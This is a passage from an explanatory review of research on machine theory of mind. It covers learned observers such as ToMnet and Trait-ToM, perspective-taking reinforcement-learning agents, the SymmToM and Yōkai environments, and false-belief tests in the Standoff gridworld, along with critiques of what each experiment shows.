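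When the swap was out of view, the observer's predictions did not differ significantly from the behaviour of the reinforcement learners or the instance-based agents. When the swap was visible, the predictions differed significantly from the reinforcement learners' behaviour (p = 0.02) but not from the instance-based agents' behaviour (p = 0.11).

This test was easier than ToMnet's because the researchers told the observer how far away each swap was. The observer learned from past episodes how often the agent went back to the old location after swaps at different distances. Tallying these returns by distance would be enough to pass. This weakness showed in the observer's predictions for random agents, which have no belief about the blue object. They seldom went back to the old location even after a hidden swap, but the observer wrongly predicted that such swaps would change their behaviour,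 as if the agents had seen them.

In a separate experiment, Nguyen and Gonzalez compared their instance-based observer with 198 people. The observer and the people watched reinforcement learners, then predicted the learners' first move and final object in new gridworlds. The observer predicted the first move correctly 55 per cent of the time in simple gridworlds and 34 per cent in complex ones, where an unwanted object was much closer than the preferred one. For the final object, it was correct 60 and 35 per cent of the time. Guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time. People's accuracy did not differ significantly from the observer's at any level of complexity.

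None of these gridworlds included a swap, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people and the observer handle false beliefs the same way. The participants also answered questions about false beliefs in two short videos, and their scores did not correlate with how well they predicted the agents.

### Learned observers with traits and longer memories

Other researchers kept ToMnet's approach of learning from behaviour but changed the network. *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced an observer called Trait-ToM. Like ToMnet, it feeds a summary of the agent's past behaviour into the prediction net, but it also uses the summary to generate some of the net's weights, so it has a different prediction rule for each agent.

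The test used a gridworld with coloured keys and doors. An agent that prefers red finds the red door, goes to fetch the red key and returns to where it last saw the door. In some episodes, the doors change places after the agent picks up the key. The agents were scripted rather than trained by reinforcement learning. The script stored their beliefs about where things were and switched between finding, approaching and picking up objects.

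The researchers measured how much a swap changed each agent's later path and correlated this with the change that each observer predicted.

| Agent's field of view | ToMnet | Trait-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| 5 × 5 | 0.912 | 0.932 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.893 | 0.910 |
| 9 × 9 | 0.850 | 0.864 |

Trait-ToM's advantage over ToMnet is statistically significant in every row, but never more than 0.02. These scores are correlations, which ignore scale, so an observer that always predicted half the true effect could still score 1. The advantage was larger for predicting what the agent was trying to do at each step. On agents that searched by forming and testing guesses, Trait-ToM was right 82.1 per cent of the time and ToMnet 75.9 per cent. Both had been trained with the agents' actual intentions as labels.

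Nguyen and colleagues also gave the observers' predictions to an assistant that could tell a mistaken agent what to do, with a penalty for each intervention. Assistants using Trait-ToM helped agents reach the right door more often than those using ToMnet. Among assistants trained by reinforcement learning, those using Trait-ToM also intervened less. The assistant could see the whole board, so it always knew where the door was. It needed the observer to predict the agent's goal and whether the agent was about to go the wrong way. Better predictions of either would have improved its results, so the improvement can't be credited to false-belief understanding alone.

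The same group then designed a test that demands more memory from the observer. In *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), an agent starts in a room with several keys, passes through a room of irrelevant balls and reaches a third room, where the colour of a box shows which key it needs. It then goes back for the key, but the keys may have changed places. The observer sees only the room the agent is in. To predict where the agent will go, the observer has to remember the colour of the box and where the keys were at the start.

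Nguyen and colleagues' observer, ToMMY, stores each step of the agent's past episodes separately, whereas ToMnet compresses them into one summary. ToMMY searches this store using the ten moments in the current episode that most resemble the present situation, then weights those moments again by how much they matter for the prediction. A chart in the paper shows that ToMMY predicted the agent's path more accurately than ToMnet when the agent returned to the key room. In the paper's examples, ToMMY gave most weight to moments in the key room and the box room, which were the ones it needed.

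This test had no equivalent of the memory question that children answer in the Sally-Anne test. ToMnet may have done worse because it did not retain where the keys had been, in which case its result would not show whether it could account for a false belief.

### Observers with a separate place for belief

*Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) divides the observer into three modules. The first updates a map of what the observed person believes, the second uses this map to infer where they intend to go, and the third predicts their next action. Only the second module is a neural network; the others are written as rules, because a fully learned network would not necessarily use its middle layers to represent beliefs and intentions.

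One study used recordings of 75 people's attempts at a search-and-rescue mission in the video game *Minecraft*. Its observer, a neural network, predicted the next room or victim a player would go to with 73.0 per cent accuracy. This rose to 84.0 per cent when the researchers made parts of the network correspond to ten labelled concepts, such as "critical victim in field of view". Three of these concepts recorded what the experimenters had told each player about the mission. Without those three, accuracy fell to 69.2 per cent, so the improvement depended on information about what the players knew.

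Oguntola and colleagues say that discovering false beliefs is one reason to build such observers, but they did not test whether theirs could do so. Their task could have allowed such a test. Players had seen the building's original layout, and rubble and new openings had changed it by the time of the mission, so some players may have headed for doors that were now blocked. However, the belief map started out uniform, with no record of the layout the players had seen.

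ToMnet's belief read-out depended on the agents' own reports. Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024), in *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, proposed that an observer could learn from its own beliefs instead. When the observer searches for a target itself, it has access to both its movements and its belief state at each step. It can learn from these pairs, then apply what it has learned to others.

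One version of the observer learned to predict an agent's beliefs as well as its targets and actions, and another did not learn to predict beliefs. Both had to work out which of four identical objects the agent was looking for. The version that predicted beliefs reached 72.43 per cent accuracy at best. Averaged over all situations, its advantage was never more than 1.9 percentage points. The advantage reached 7 points (58.2 against 51.1 per cent) when the agent couldn't yet see its target, and was largest, at 12.8 points, when other objects stood in line with the target. Accuracy fell somewhat when the agents planned less thoroughly or moved more slowly than those in training.

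The agents in the hidden-target condition didn't know where the target was, but they had no false belief about it, because no object moved after an agent had seen it. Bianco and colleagues nevertheless say that the condition closely resembles a false-belief test. They suggest that learning about beliefs helped mainly by making the network less likely to memorise its training examples. If so, the better predictions wouldn't show that the network was using the predicted belief to work out where the agent would go.

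### Built-in and learned beliefs

A Bayesian observer can deal with a new wall or a fourth food truck without retraining, because the same rules still determine what the agent sees and how its beliefs change. It will handle a false belief in any world its designer can describe. But the designer has to specify how the agent sees, what it might want and how it plans, and the predictions get worse if the agent works differently. In five of the 78 scenarios that Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used, the student took a longer route than necessary, and no combination of beliefs and desires in the model could make that route rational. If agents forget, the designer has to add forgetting, as Oguntola and colleagues did by making each belief fade at every step.

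A learned observer can pick up such habits from the agents' behaviour. It needs no hand-written model of the agent and no variable for belief, although Trait-ToM and ToMMY both used labelled intentions in training. But training rewards only correct predictions about the agents and worlds in the data. An observer that has learned to ignore swaps more than two squares away will predict as well on that data as one that infers what the agent believes, but it may fail when a wall hides a swap on the next square.

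## Do agents trained by reward learn what another agent can see?

An acting agent, unlike an observer such as ToMnet, learns only from its own reward, so it will keep track of what another agent sees or knows only if that helps it get more reward. In the simplest tasks where this helps, the reward depends on what the other agent can see at that moment, and in harder ones it depends on what that agent has found out during the episode.

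### A subordinate, a dominant and one piece of food

*Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) bases its task on competitive feeding experiments with chimpanzees. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee faced each other from separate cages with food between them. Subordinates got more food when the dominant could not see one of the pieces.

The gridworld version has one piece of food and no obstacles. The learner is the subordinate, which starts in the leftmost column. The food and the dominant appear at random in an area of 5 by 5 squares. The dominant neither moves nor learns, and its visual field is 180 degrees, so it sees the food unless the food is behind it. The subordinate earns 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant can't see, loses 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see, and loses 0.1 per step. An episode ends when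 the subordinate eats or after 100 steps, so a subordinate that never eats loses 10 points in total. One that always ate would earn 1,000 in roughly half of the episodes and lose 1,000 in the rest.

To choose correctly, the subordinate has to combine the dominant's position and orientation with the position of the food. The calculation is short. For example, a dominant facing east sees the food unless the food is to its west. The subordinate also needs some memory, because it turns as it walks and may lose sight of the dominant.

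Labash and colleagues trained the subordinate with a dueling Q-network, which estimates the total future reward *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s*. It calculates this from two other estimates:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) + [*A*(*s*, *a*) − maxₐ′ *A*(*s*, *a′*)]

*V*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s*, and *A*(*s*, *a*) measures how good an action is compared with the others. The bracket is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. If *V* is 990 and the advantages of going forward and turning left are 5 and 2, their *Q* values are 990 and 987. The agent acts entirely at random at first, but by the end of training it takes the action with the highest *Q* value nine times in ten and a random action otherwise. The network was small, had a recurrent layer for memory, and was trained for 20 million steps.

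### Which version was harder to learn

The researchers wanted to know whether the task is easier with a map or from the agent's own viewpoint. An allocentric input is a map with a fixed north that shows where everything is and which way both agents face. An egocentric input places the subordinate at a fixed point and rotates the world around it when it turns. The actions were also either allocentric (north, south, east and west) or egocentric (forward, backward, left and right).

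The first test involved no walking. A network without memory was given the starting position and learned from labelled examples to predict whether the dominant could see the food. With the map as input, its accuracy passed 90 per cent after four rounds of training and was almost perfect after 20. With the egocentric input, it was only about 83 per cent after 20 rounds.

When agents had to learn from reward and walk to the food, the order reversed. Agents with egocentric input and egocentric actions ate the food in 93.38 per cent of the cases where it was safe, and left it alone in 99.3 per cent of the cases where the dominant could see it. With map input and compass actions, the figures were 78.49 and 95.89 per cent, and map input with egocentric actions gave similar results. Agents with egocentric input and compass actions did worst, eating the food in only 32.59 per cent of the safe cases.

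Labash and colleagues attribute this to what each agent has to work out before it can move. An agent that sees food straight ahead and can move "forward" has a simple rule to learn. If its only actions are compass directions, it also has to know which way it is facing, which its egocentric input doesn't include. An agent with a map knows its heading but has to calculate whether the food is in front of it. The worst agents therefore had trouble with navigation, whatever they had learned about the dominant. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the networks' internal activations, and in three of the four kinds of agent it reliably predicted whether the dominant saw the food. Only one kind performed well, so at least two of the others had this information but didn't use it well.

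A high score for avoidance means little unless the agent also eats when it is safe, because an agent that never moves will leave the food alone every time it should. The test also used the same range of starting positions as training. Egocentric agents have 26,400 possible starting positions (25 squares for the food, 24 for the dominant, four orientations and 11 starting squares for the subordinate). Since 20 million steps make at least 200,000 episodes, the agents had started from each position more than seven times on average. Their scores show that reward is enough to teach the task, but not that the agents could handle an unfamiliar layout.

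Labash and colleagues write that their agents used "more simple cues" and probably did not reconstruct the dominant's view. Psychologists distinguish level 1 perspective taking, knowing whether someone sees a thing, from level 2, knowing how it looks to them. *Perspective-Taking* illustrates level 2 with a 6 on a table that looks like a 9 to a person sitting opposite. The subordinate's task needs only level 1. Labash and colleagues call their agents' ability level 0 because children and chimpanzees pass level 1 tasks without being trained on them.

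Other researchers have designed agents to reconstruct another's view. In *Perspective-Shifted Neuro-Symbolic World Models*, Alcedo, Lima and Alami (2025) trained an agent to follow a person through an unfamiliar gridworld. The agent first learns to predict how its view changes as it moves. It then simulates walking to where the person stands and uses the predicted view as an estimate of what the person can see. Agents with this estimate earned substantially more reward than agents that received random noise in its place, though less than agents with perfect information about the person. But noise may be worse than no estimate, and Alcedo and colleagues did not test an agent that had only its own view.

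### From perspective taking to false belief

The subordinate's task depends on what the dominant sees, not on what it believes. The dominant has no memory and no goal, and the environment imposes the penalty. Replacing the dominant with a lamp that lights half the board, and rewarding the subordinate for eating in the dark, would leave the task unchanged. The food never moves, so the dominant can't have an outdated belief about where it is, and the right choice depends only on present positions.

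A false-belief version needs a dominant that remembers where it last saw the food and goes there. The food must be able to move while the dominant is looking away, and it must end up hidden, or the dominant could see its new location. The final scene must also look the same after different histories, so that the subordinate can't choose correctly from it alone.

Suppose the food always ends up in the right-hand of two closed boxes, and the subordinate has watched everything. It earns 1 for reaching the food alone and loses 2 if it meets the dominant there.

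| What the dominant saw | Where it goes | Should the subordinate go for the food? |
|---|---|---|
| The food going into the right-hand box at the start | Right | No |
| The food going into the left-hand box, but not its move to the right | Left | Yes |
| The food going into the left-hand box and its move to the right | Right | No |
| Nothing | Either box | No |

The false-belief trial is in the second row. A subordinate that has learned only to check where the dominant is currently looking can't tell this trial from the others. The rule "go if the dominant missed the last event" gives the correct answer in the first three rows but fails in the fourth, where the dominant is ignorant and has an even chance of choosing the right-hand box. In that case, going for the food would lose half a point on average.

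Labash and colleagues suggest future work on tasks that depend on whether the dominant saw the food earlier. The subordinate would then have to remember what the dominant saw, but the dominant would have a false belief only if the food then moved. The Standoff tasks, described in the next section, use competitive feeding to test for such false beliefs. If the subordinate could move the food itself, it might also learn to cause the dominant's mistake. A later section covers agents that mislead others.

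Reward can also improve a language model's answers to questions about Sally-Anne-style stories. In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on ToMi, a set of such stories, from 55.4 to 85.6 per cent. The model only answers questions, so it never has to act on what a character believes.

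### Working out what the others know

Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022), in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, designed a task in which rewards depend on what other agents have learned earlier in the episode. They wanted every agent to be in the same position, unlike in experiments where one agent watches and another acts, or one speaks and another listens. They set four conditions for this symmetric theory of mind. All agents have the same possible actions, and no agent can observe everything. Each agent can observe something of the others, because otherwise it could not estimate what they know. Finally, gathering information must be beneficial, and the best policy must require each agent to consider more than its own knowledge.

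Their gridworld, SymmToM, contains three or four agents and several pieces of information. On every turn, an agent moves and says one piece that it knows. It can see the whole board but hears only agents on neighbouring squares. It earns 1 point for each new piece it hears and 1 for each listener who didn't already know the piece it said. Everyone knows which pieces each agent started with. Once an agent has every piece, it can go to its own recharge base, which gives a large reward (12 points with three agents and six pieces) and erases everything the agent has learned from others. Without the bases, the agents could gather in one spot, tell one another everything and have nothing left to do.

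An agent can see two others standing together without hearing what they say. Suppose red sees green next to blue on the far side of the board, and believes that green knows pieces 1 and 2 while blue knows only piece 1. Red could later earn a point by telling blue piece 2, but only if green hasn't already done so.

The basic learner was MADDPG, a standard method for training several agents together. Each agent has one network that chooses its actions and another that estimates how good they are. The second network can use information from all the agents, but only during training. MADDPG has no memory, so Sclar and colleagues also tested a recurrent version. They then built three versions for this task, in which each agent keeps a table of the pieces it thinks each other agent knows. The agent fills in the table from what it has said and heard, and the versions differ in how they treat conversations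 it can't hear. In the conservative version, the agent assumes that nobody learned anything from them. In the greedy version, it assumes that each speaker shared the piece that the fewest listeners knew, so red would conclude that green told blue piece 2. In the third, it learns to estimate the probability of each piece.

For comparison, an "oracle" version of MADDPG received the true state of every agent's knowledge. Sclar and colleagues also wrote a fixed script in which all agents go to the centre, recite the pieces they know in turn, visit their bases once they have everything, and return. They trained the learners for 60,000 episodes from nine random starting points in each of twelve settings. These are some of the average rewards per agent from the results table in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*:

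| Agents | Grid width | Pieces | MADDPG | Recurrent | Best tailored | Oracle | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 40 | 39 | 41 | 42 | 39 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 19 | 26 | 48 | 53 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 33 | 24 | 61 | 40 | 58 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 34 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 16 | 33 | 99 |

MADDPG earned an average of 50 per cent of the oracle's reward across the twelve settings, the recurrent version 54 per cent, and the best tailored version 76 per cent. The last figure is somewhat inflated because it uses the best of three versions in each setting. The tailored agents beat the oracle in one setting, with a score of 61, but their results there varied widely between runs.

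Sclar and colleagues conclude that theory of mind and memory are vital for doing well, but their comparison doesn't separate the two. MADDPG can't remember which pieces it has itself heard, so the oracle has the advantage of knowing its own state as well as everyone else's. The recurrent version could in principle remember both, so the best tailored agents' 42 per cent average advantage over it is better evidence that an explicit record of others' knowledge helps. An agent with a record of only its own knowledge would have shown how much of the improvement came from tracking the others.

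The script's results are harder to reconcile with their conclusion. The scripted agent considers only its own knowledge, yet it earned more than the oracle in nine of the twelve settings. A better policy that uses what others know may exist, so SymmToM could still meet the fourth condition. But a high reward in SymmToM doesn't show that an agent has modelled the others. Part of the learners' shortfall must also come from poor movement and coordination, which perfect information did not fix.

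Sclar and colleagues also ran tests modelled on the Sally-Anne task, in which they controlled or immobilised every agent but one. In one test, the free agent should go right only if it infers that two agents it can't hear have shared their information. The learned agents generally failed this test. But in another test that required second-order reasoning, the greedy agents moved optimally in 75 per cent of trials, compared with 33 per cent for the best untrained agents. The oracle always failed a simple memory test on the small board, because it went to a different agent that also offered a reward. The researchers add that immobilising agents may mislead the learner, which might take a partner's stillness to mean that meeting it is pointless.

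Unlike the subordinate's task, SymmToM requires belief tracking, because two identical boards can call for different actions depending on which agents have met. The learner has to work out what other agents know and don't know. The pieces of information never change, so an agent can lack one but can't hold a false belief about it. False beliefs arise only about what others know, as when red wrongly assumes that green has told blue something. To exploit red's mistake, another agent would need second-order theory of mind, and Sclar and colleagues left models of that kind for future work.

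### Tracking beliefs with an unfamiliar partner

Agents that train together can also earn rewards by developing private conventions. *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a cooperative card game in which players group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards, moves one, and then reveals or places a hint card. The others see which cards the player looked at, but not their colours. Suppose you know that card 1 is blue, and your partner looks at cards 1 and 2 and then puts them together. You can infer that card 2 is blue too.

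Players can end the game whenever they think the cards are sorted, and the scoring rewards ending early. If they win with four hint cards still face down, those cards are worth 20 points, compared with only 4 for placing them correctly. Stopping too soon loses the game, so a good player has to judge how far to trust what it has inferred from its partner's moves.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested three methods for training agents to work with strangers. In Hanabi, an older cooperative card game, agents trained separately by these methods play almost perfectly together. In Yōkai, they did consistently worse with unfamiliar partners than with their training partners. They were also worse at judging when to stop, and their networks represented beliefs less accurately.

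The drop in performance shows that a high score with a familiar partner can depend on conventions that a stranger doesn't share. It doesn't show that the agents ignored their partners' knowledge during training. An agent can know which cards any partner has looked at and still misread a stranger's moves, because the stranger may group two cards for a different reason. Yōkai also allows false beliefs, since hints need not be truthful and a player can misread a move, but the game's score doesn't distinguish a player's failure to notice a partner's mistake from the player's own mistake about the cards.

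## Does competence at belief tasks carry over to situations left out of training?

The Yōkai players did worse with strangers, whose conventions they didn't share. An agent can also meet a familiar kind of rival in an unfamiliar situation. If it has only competed with well-informed rivals, it may not know what to do when one of them is mistaken. Children usually take the Sally-Anne test without having practised it, whereas a network that has trained on every kind of false belief in a test may have learned the answers. Researchers can check for this by leaving some belief situations out of training and then testing the network on them. Standoff, a gridworld based on competitive feeding experiments with chimpanzees, allows this.

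### Competitive feeding

*Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call and colleagues, 2000) reported the original experiments. Dominant chimpanzees got almost all the food they could easily see and reach, but subordinates often got the food when they had the better view of it. A subordinate could have done this by avoiding whatever the dominant was walking towards, so in some trials Hare and colleagues gave the subordinate a small head start, making it choose before the dominant came in.

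Other researchers disputed what this showed. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, ran eight experiments to replicate the result and test other explanations. The subordinate chimpanzees in their experiments also got more of the hidden food than of the visible food. Braeuer, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees really know what others can see in a competitive situation*, found that subordinates did target the hidden piece, but that this depended on the space where the animals competed.

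Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, tested whether subordinate chimpanzees take into account what a dominant has seen earlier, rather than what it can see now. They put the food on the subordinate's side of two opaque barriers. In some trials the dominant had not seen them hide it, and in others they moved it after the dominant had stopped watching. According to the Open University, the subordinates distinguished informed dominants from uninformed ones, but not uninformed dominants from misinformed ones. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, in *Standoff* (2024), interpret the results more generously, saying that chimpanzees could tell all three apart when only one piece of food was involved, but not when the dominant knew about one piece and was wrong or ignorant about another. But with a single piece, the subordinate's best move is the same whether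 the dominant is ignorant or mistaken, so its choice can't show whether it knows the difference.

A subordinate might also just avoid any food that a dominant has ever looked at, an explanation known as the "evil eye" hypothesis. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) tested this with a game in which two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three buckets. Both saw one piece of food go into a bucket, but only the subject saw a second piece go into another. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* reports that subjects avoided the first piece when the competitor had already chosen and had probably taken it. In the control condition, the subject chose first and had no reason to avoid either piece.

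Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess…*, thought that an animal could pass such tests by responding to visible cues, and they proposed a more systematic three-stage version. *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) describes the stages. In the first, the subject looks for food with no rival present. In the second, it faces a dominant animal that always goes for the larger of two pieces, and it advances to the third stage only if it learns to take the smaller one. The third stage has at least eight scenarios: informed control, partially uninformed, removed informed, removed uninformed, moved, replaced, misinformed and swapped. They differ only in when the experimenters block the dominant animal's view, place or move the food, and release the animals.

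A subject can learn from the first two stages to take the larger piece when alone and the smaller piece when it has a rival. This rule fails in the partially uninformed scenario, where the dominant sees only the smaller piece go into its bucket, so it heads for that piece and leaves the larger one free. The third stage contains many such scenarios, so a subject that passes all of them without having practised them is unlikely to be following a simple rule.

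### The Standoff gridworld

Standoff is played on an eight-by-eight grid, with five boxes between the agent under test, called the player, and its rival. Two treats of different sizes go into boxes one at a time. They may then move to other boxes or trade places. Each treat is visible briefly as it is placed or moved. An opaque wall sometimes blocks the rival's view of the boxes, and the player can see when this happens. Both then choose a box, and curtains between them prevent either from reacting to the other's moves. The boxes are closer to the rival, so the rival wins if both choose the same one.

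The rival is a script with a memory of the treats it has seen. It goes to where it last saw the larger treat. If it has never seen the larger treat, it goes for the smaller one, and if it has seen neither, it goes to the closest box. It assumes that nothing changes while its view is blocked. The player should take the best treat that the rival will leave.

In the hardest kind of trial, the rival's false belief leads it to the larger treat. With the boxes numbered 1 to 5, the larger treat goes into box 2 while the wall blocks the rival's view. The rival then sees the smaller treat go into box 4. The wall returns, and the two treats swap places. The rival has never seen the larger treat, so it thinks there is only a small one, in box 4. It goes there and finds the larger treat. The player should therefore take the smaller treat from box 2.

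Small changes to this sequence change the correct answer:

| What happens | Rival goes to | Player should take |
|---|---|---|
| Larger treat into box 2 unseen, smaller into box 4 in view | Box 4 | Larger, box 2 |
| The same, then the treats trade places unseen | Box 4 | Smaller, box 2 |
| The same as the first row, then the larger treat moves to box 5 unseen | Box 4 | Larger, box 5 |
| Larger treat into box 2 and smaller into box 4, both in view, then they trade places unseen | Box 2 | Larger, box 4 |
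| The same, but they trade places in view | Box 4 | Smaller, box 2 |

A player could get four of these five right with the rule "take the larger treat unless the rival saw where it ended up". That rule fails in the second row, where the player has to work out which box the rival will choose and what is now inside it. The player could do this by attributing a belief to the rival, or by using the behaviour rule that a rival goes to where it last saw the best treat.

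Michelson and colleagues built Standoff to support reinforcement learning. They warn that with *n* boxes, the larger treat must be worth more than *n* times the smaller one, or a player might do best by always settling for the smaller treat. A small penalty for choosing an empty box discourages guessing. The environment can also include several rivals that have seen different things, with only one of them free to compete. A player that only labels each event "seen" or "unseen" would fail there, because it would also need to remember who saw what.

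### Training on some beliefs and testing on others

For their 2024 experiment, Michelson and colleagues generated sequences with two placements and up to two later moves, and varied which of these the rival saw. This gave 296 orderings of events. Varying the timing and the boxes brought the total to 47,040 trials.

They divided the trials into 18 regimes according to what the rival believed and whether it was present. The rival could have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about each of the two treats, which makes nine combinations, each with the rival either present or absent. When the rival was absent, they labelled the regime by what a rival in that position would have believed. The trial in which the rival finds the larger treat by accident belongs to the regime where it has no belief about the larger treat and a false belief about the smaller one.

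The player was a convolutional LSTM, a recurrent network with convolutional layers that detect patterns in the grid. It had no module for modeling mental states. It received five successive views of the grid and had to identify the best of the five boxes.

The researchers trained these networks by supervised learning, supplying the correct box for every training trial, so the networks neither walked to a box nor earned a reward. Joel Michelson had reported in *Theory of Mind: A Familiar Aspect of Humanity to Give Machines* (2023) that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms could learn a preliminary navigation task in Standoff, but that none performed consistently on the theory-of-mind tasks. Supervised learning avoids the navigation problems that affected some of Labash and colleagues' agents, which makes a wrong choice easier to interpret, but it can't test what an agent would learn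 from reward alone.

The researchers chose 31 sets of regimes and trained three networks on each set, starting from different random weights. Three of the sets were broad: all the regimes with a rival, all the regimes without one, and all 18 together. Networks trained on these broad sets reached at least 97 per cent accuracy on the regimes they had trained on, so the architecture could learn the task. Networks trained on the narrower sets also did well on their own training regimes.

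Accuracy on new regimes was often close to perfect when the same size of treat was usually the right choice, and low otherwise. One set of networks trained on every regime without a rival, plus the regime in which the rival knows where both treats are. These regimes correspond to the first two stages of Penn and Povinelli's design. The networks did not generalise well to any regime in which the rival was uninformed or misinformed.

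Networks trained on other regimes also struggled with the regime that includes accidental success. In that regime, the rival makes the best choice by accident in 34.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20 per cent or less in every other regime. A player that always took the larger treat would be right in only about two-thirds of the regime's trials, and one that always took the smaller treat would do worse.

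### Reading the successes and failures

Some networks trained on a single regime, which had no rival, still performed strongly on two regimes in which a rival had a false belief about the larger treat. In those regimes, the rival goes to the wrong box and leaves the larger treat free, so the player should take it, as it would if it were alone. Anyone who tested only these regimes might conclude that the networks understood false beliefs.

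The failures are also hard to interpret. Most networks trained on one regime without a rival did poorly on the other regimes without a rival. Beliefs don't matter in these trials, because the player only has to find the larger treat, so the networks must have had trouble following the treats through unfamiliar sequences of events. The same trouble may partly explain why a network fails on a new kind of false belief.

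Chance also affected the results. One set of three networks was trained only with rivals that knew where both treats were, then tested with rivals that were right about the larger treat and wrong about the smaller. The player should take the smaller treat in both cases. The three networks differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, yet their accuracy had a standard deviation of 24 per cent. When results vary that much, an average across three networks is imprecise.

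Michelson and colleagues conclude that their model tends to learn shallow patterns instead of making accurate inferences. That fits the results, but some of the training sets lacked the information needed to do better. If a network has only seen rivals that know where both treats are, "the rival takes the larger treat" and "the rival goes to where it last saw the larger treat" predict the same choices. Nothing in the training data favours the second rule, although only that rule works when the rival is mistaken. Chimpanzees and children come to the test with years of experience of others who missed something. Penn and Povinelli's first two stages check that a subject can use such knowledge, but they don't provide it.

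This may help explain why ToMnet did better after training without swaps. The agents it watched had a limited view, which affected their behaviour, whereas a fully informed rival in Standoff gives no evidence that an agent's choices depend on what it has seen.

### Replacing one part of the reasoning at a time

When a single network answers with the wrong box, the error doesn't show whether it failed to track a treat, account for the wall or predict what the rival would do. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task* (2025), separated these steps. They based their design on simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in the same position and using their own mental processes as a model. One chain of modules works out what the player sees and believes, and a parallel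 chain does the same for the rival.

| Module | What it works out | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Treat perception | Where each treat is visible at each step | Read the treats' positions from the grid |
| Vision | Whether the rival can see at each step | Check the squares where the wall appears |
| Presence | Whether there is a rival | Check the rival's square at the first step |
| Belief | Where the player or the rival thinks the treats are at the end | Give most weight to the latest sighting |
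| Decision | Which box the player or the rival will choose | Take the larger treat if possible, otherwise the smaller |

The belief rule weights a sighting at step *t* by *e*²ᵗ. Suppose the player sees the larger treat in box 3 at step 2 and in box 1 at step 4. The later sighting gets *e*⁴, or about 55, times as much weight, so the player believes the larger treat is in box 1. If the wall blocked the rival's view at step 4, the rival's chain contains only the earlier sighting, and the same rule assigns the rival a false belief that the treat is in box 3. The player's decision module then receives the rival's predicted choice along with the player's own belief.

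With every module written by hand, the system chose the correct box in every trial. The researchers then replaced each module in turn with random outputs. Randomising the player's decision module reduced accuracy to 20 per cent, which is chance with five boxes. In trials without a rival, randomising the predictions of what the rival saw, believed or chose did not reduce accuracy. In trials that included false beliefs, randomising the rival's vision reduced accuracy more than randomising any of the rival's other modules.

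Next, they replaced individual modules with small neural networks. In one version they replaced all the player's modules, and in another all the rival's. The remaining rules were differentiable, so an error in the final choice could be traced back through them to adjust the network. The researchers trained the network only on the correct box and never told it what the rival had seen or believed.

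Each training set included everything in the one before. The first contained trials without a rival, and the second added fully informed rivals. The third added rivals that had never seen the larger treat, or had seen neither treat, and that saw no later moves. The fourth added all the remaining trials, including every trial with a false belief. The researchers trained twenty networks on each set, selected the three that did best on held-out examples of their own training tasks, and tested those three.

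A network that learned to perceive treats for the player generalised almost perfectly to every test set, even after training without a rival. The module for the rival's vision generalised worst, though it only had to detect whether the wall was blocking the rival's view. After training on the simpler sets, the complete system with this one learned module was right on only 40 to 52 per cent of trials in the most complex set.

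The training data again explain part of this. When there is no rival, the correct box doesn't depend on the module's output. When rivals are fully informed, a network that always reports a clear view makes no errors, because the rival ends up with the same beliefs as one that saw everything. Detecting the wall improves the network's accuracy only when the rival's ignorance changes the correct answer.

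More encouragingly, the modules for the rival's treat perception and belief generalised to the complex set after training with uninformed rivals but no misinformed ones. Training with uninformed rivals was therefore enough for a learned belief module to handle false beliefs, provided that hand-written rules supplied the rest, including whether the rival could see.

Michelson and colleagues describe the overall pattern as an asymmetry between learning about oneself and learning about the rival, but there are exceptions. The player's own belief module reached only 88 per cent on the complex set, although the treats moved in the same patterns when there was no rival. The researchers suspect that a network is hard to train in the middle of a chain of fixed rules. The two sides also had unequal training, since the player's perception affects the answer in every trial and the rival's vision affects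 it in only some.

### Why shared parameters were not enough

If the player is better at reasoning about itself, it might do better by using the same network to reason about the rival. Michelson and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the "split" version, the player and the rival had separate networks. In the "shared" and "detached" versions, one network served both. The shared network learned from both uses, while the detached network learned only from the player's own experience.

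Sharing did not improve generalisation for treat perception or belief. It helped only slightly for decisions and when the researchers replaced all modules at once. No arrangement consistently did well on the complex trials.

Unlike the rival, the player saw every placement and every move, so it never had to form a belief with part of the sequence missing. A network trained on the player's experience can learn to report where a treat was at the last step, which is always correct for the player. When the same network is applied to a rival that missed the last step, it receives a kind of input that was absent from its training. Using the same parameters for the player and the rival doesn't teach the network how to handle that input.

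The researchers therefore hid some of the player's own observations during training, raising the probability of hiding each step from zero to 50 per cent over the first half. They repeated this five times for each trial, which could leave the player with five conflicting beliefs, and an extra module combined these into one. The change improved the shared network's perception of treats but did not consistently help the other modules, and some networks no longer learned even their training tasks perfectly. *A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (2025), a conference abstract by Michelson and colleagues on the same approach, also lists reversing roles with the rival as a way to give the player first-hand experience of uncertainty.

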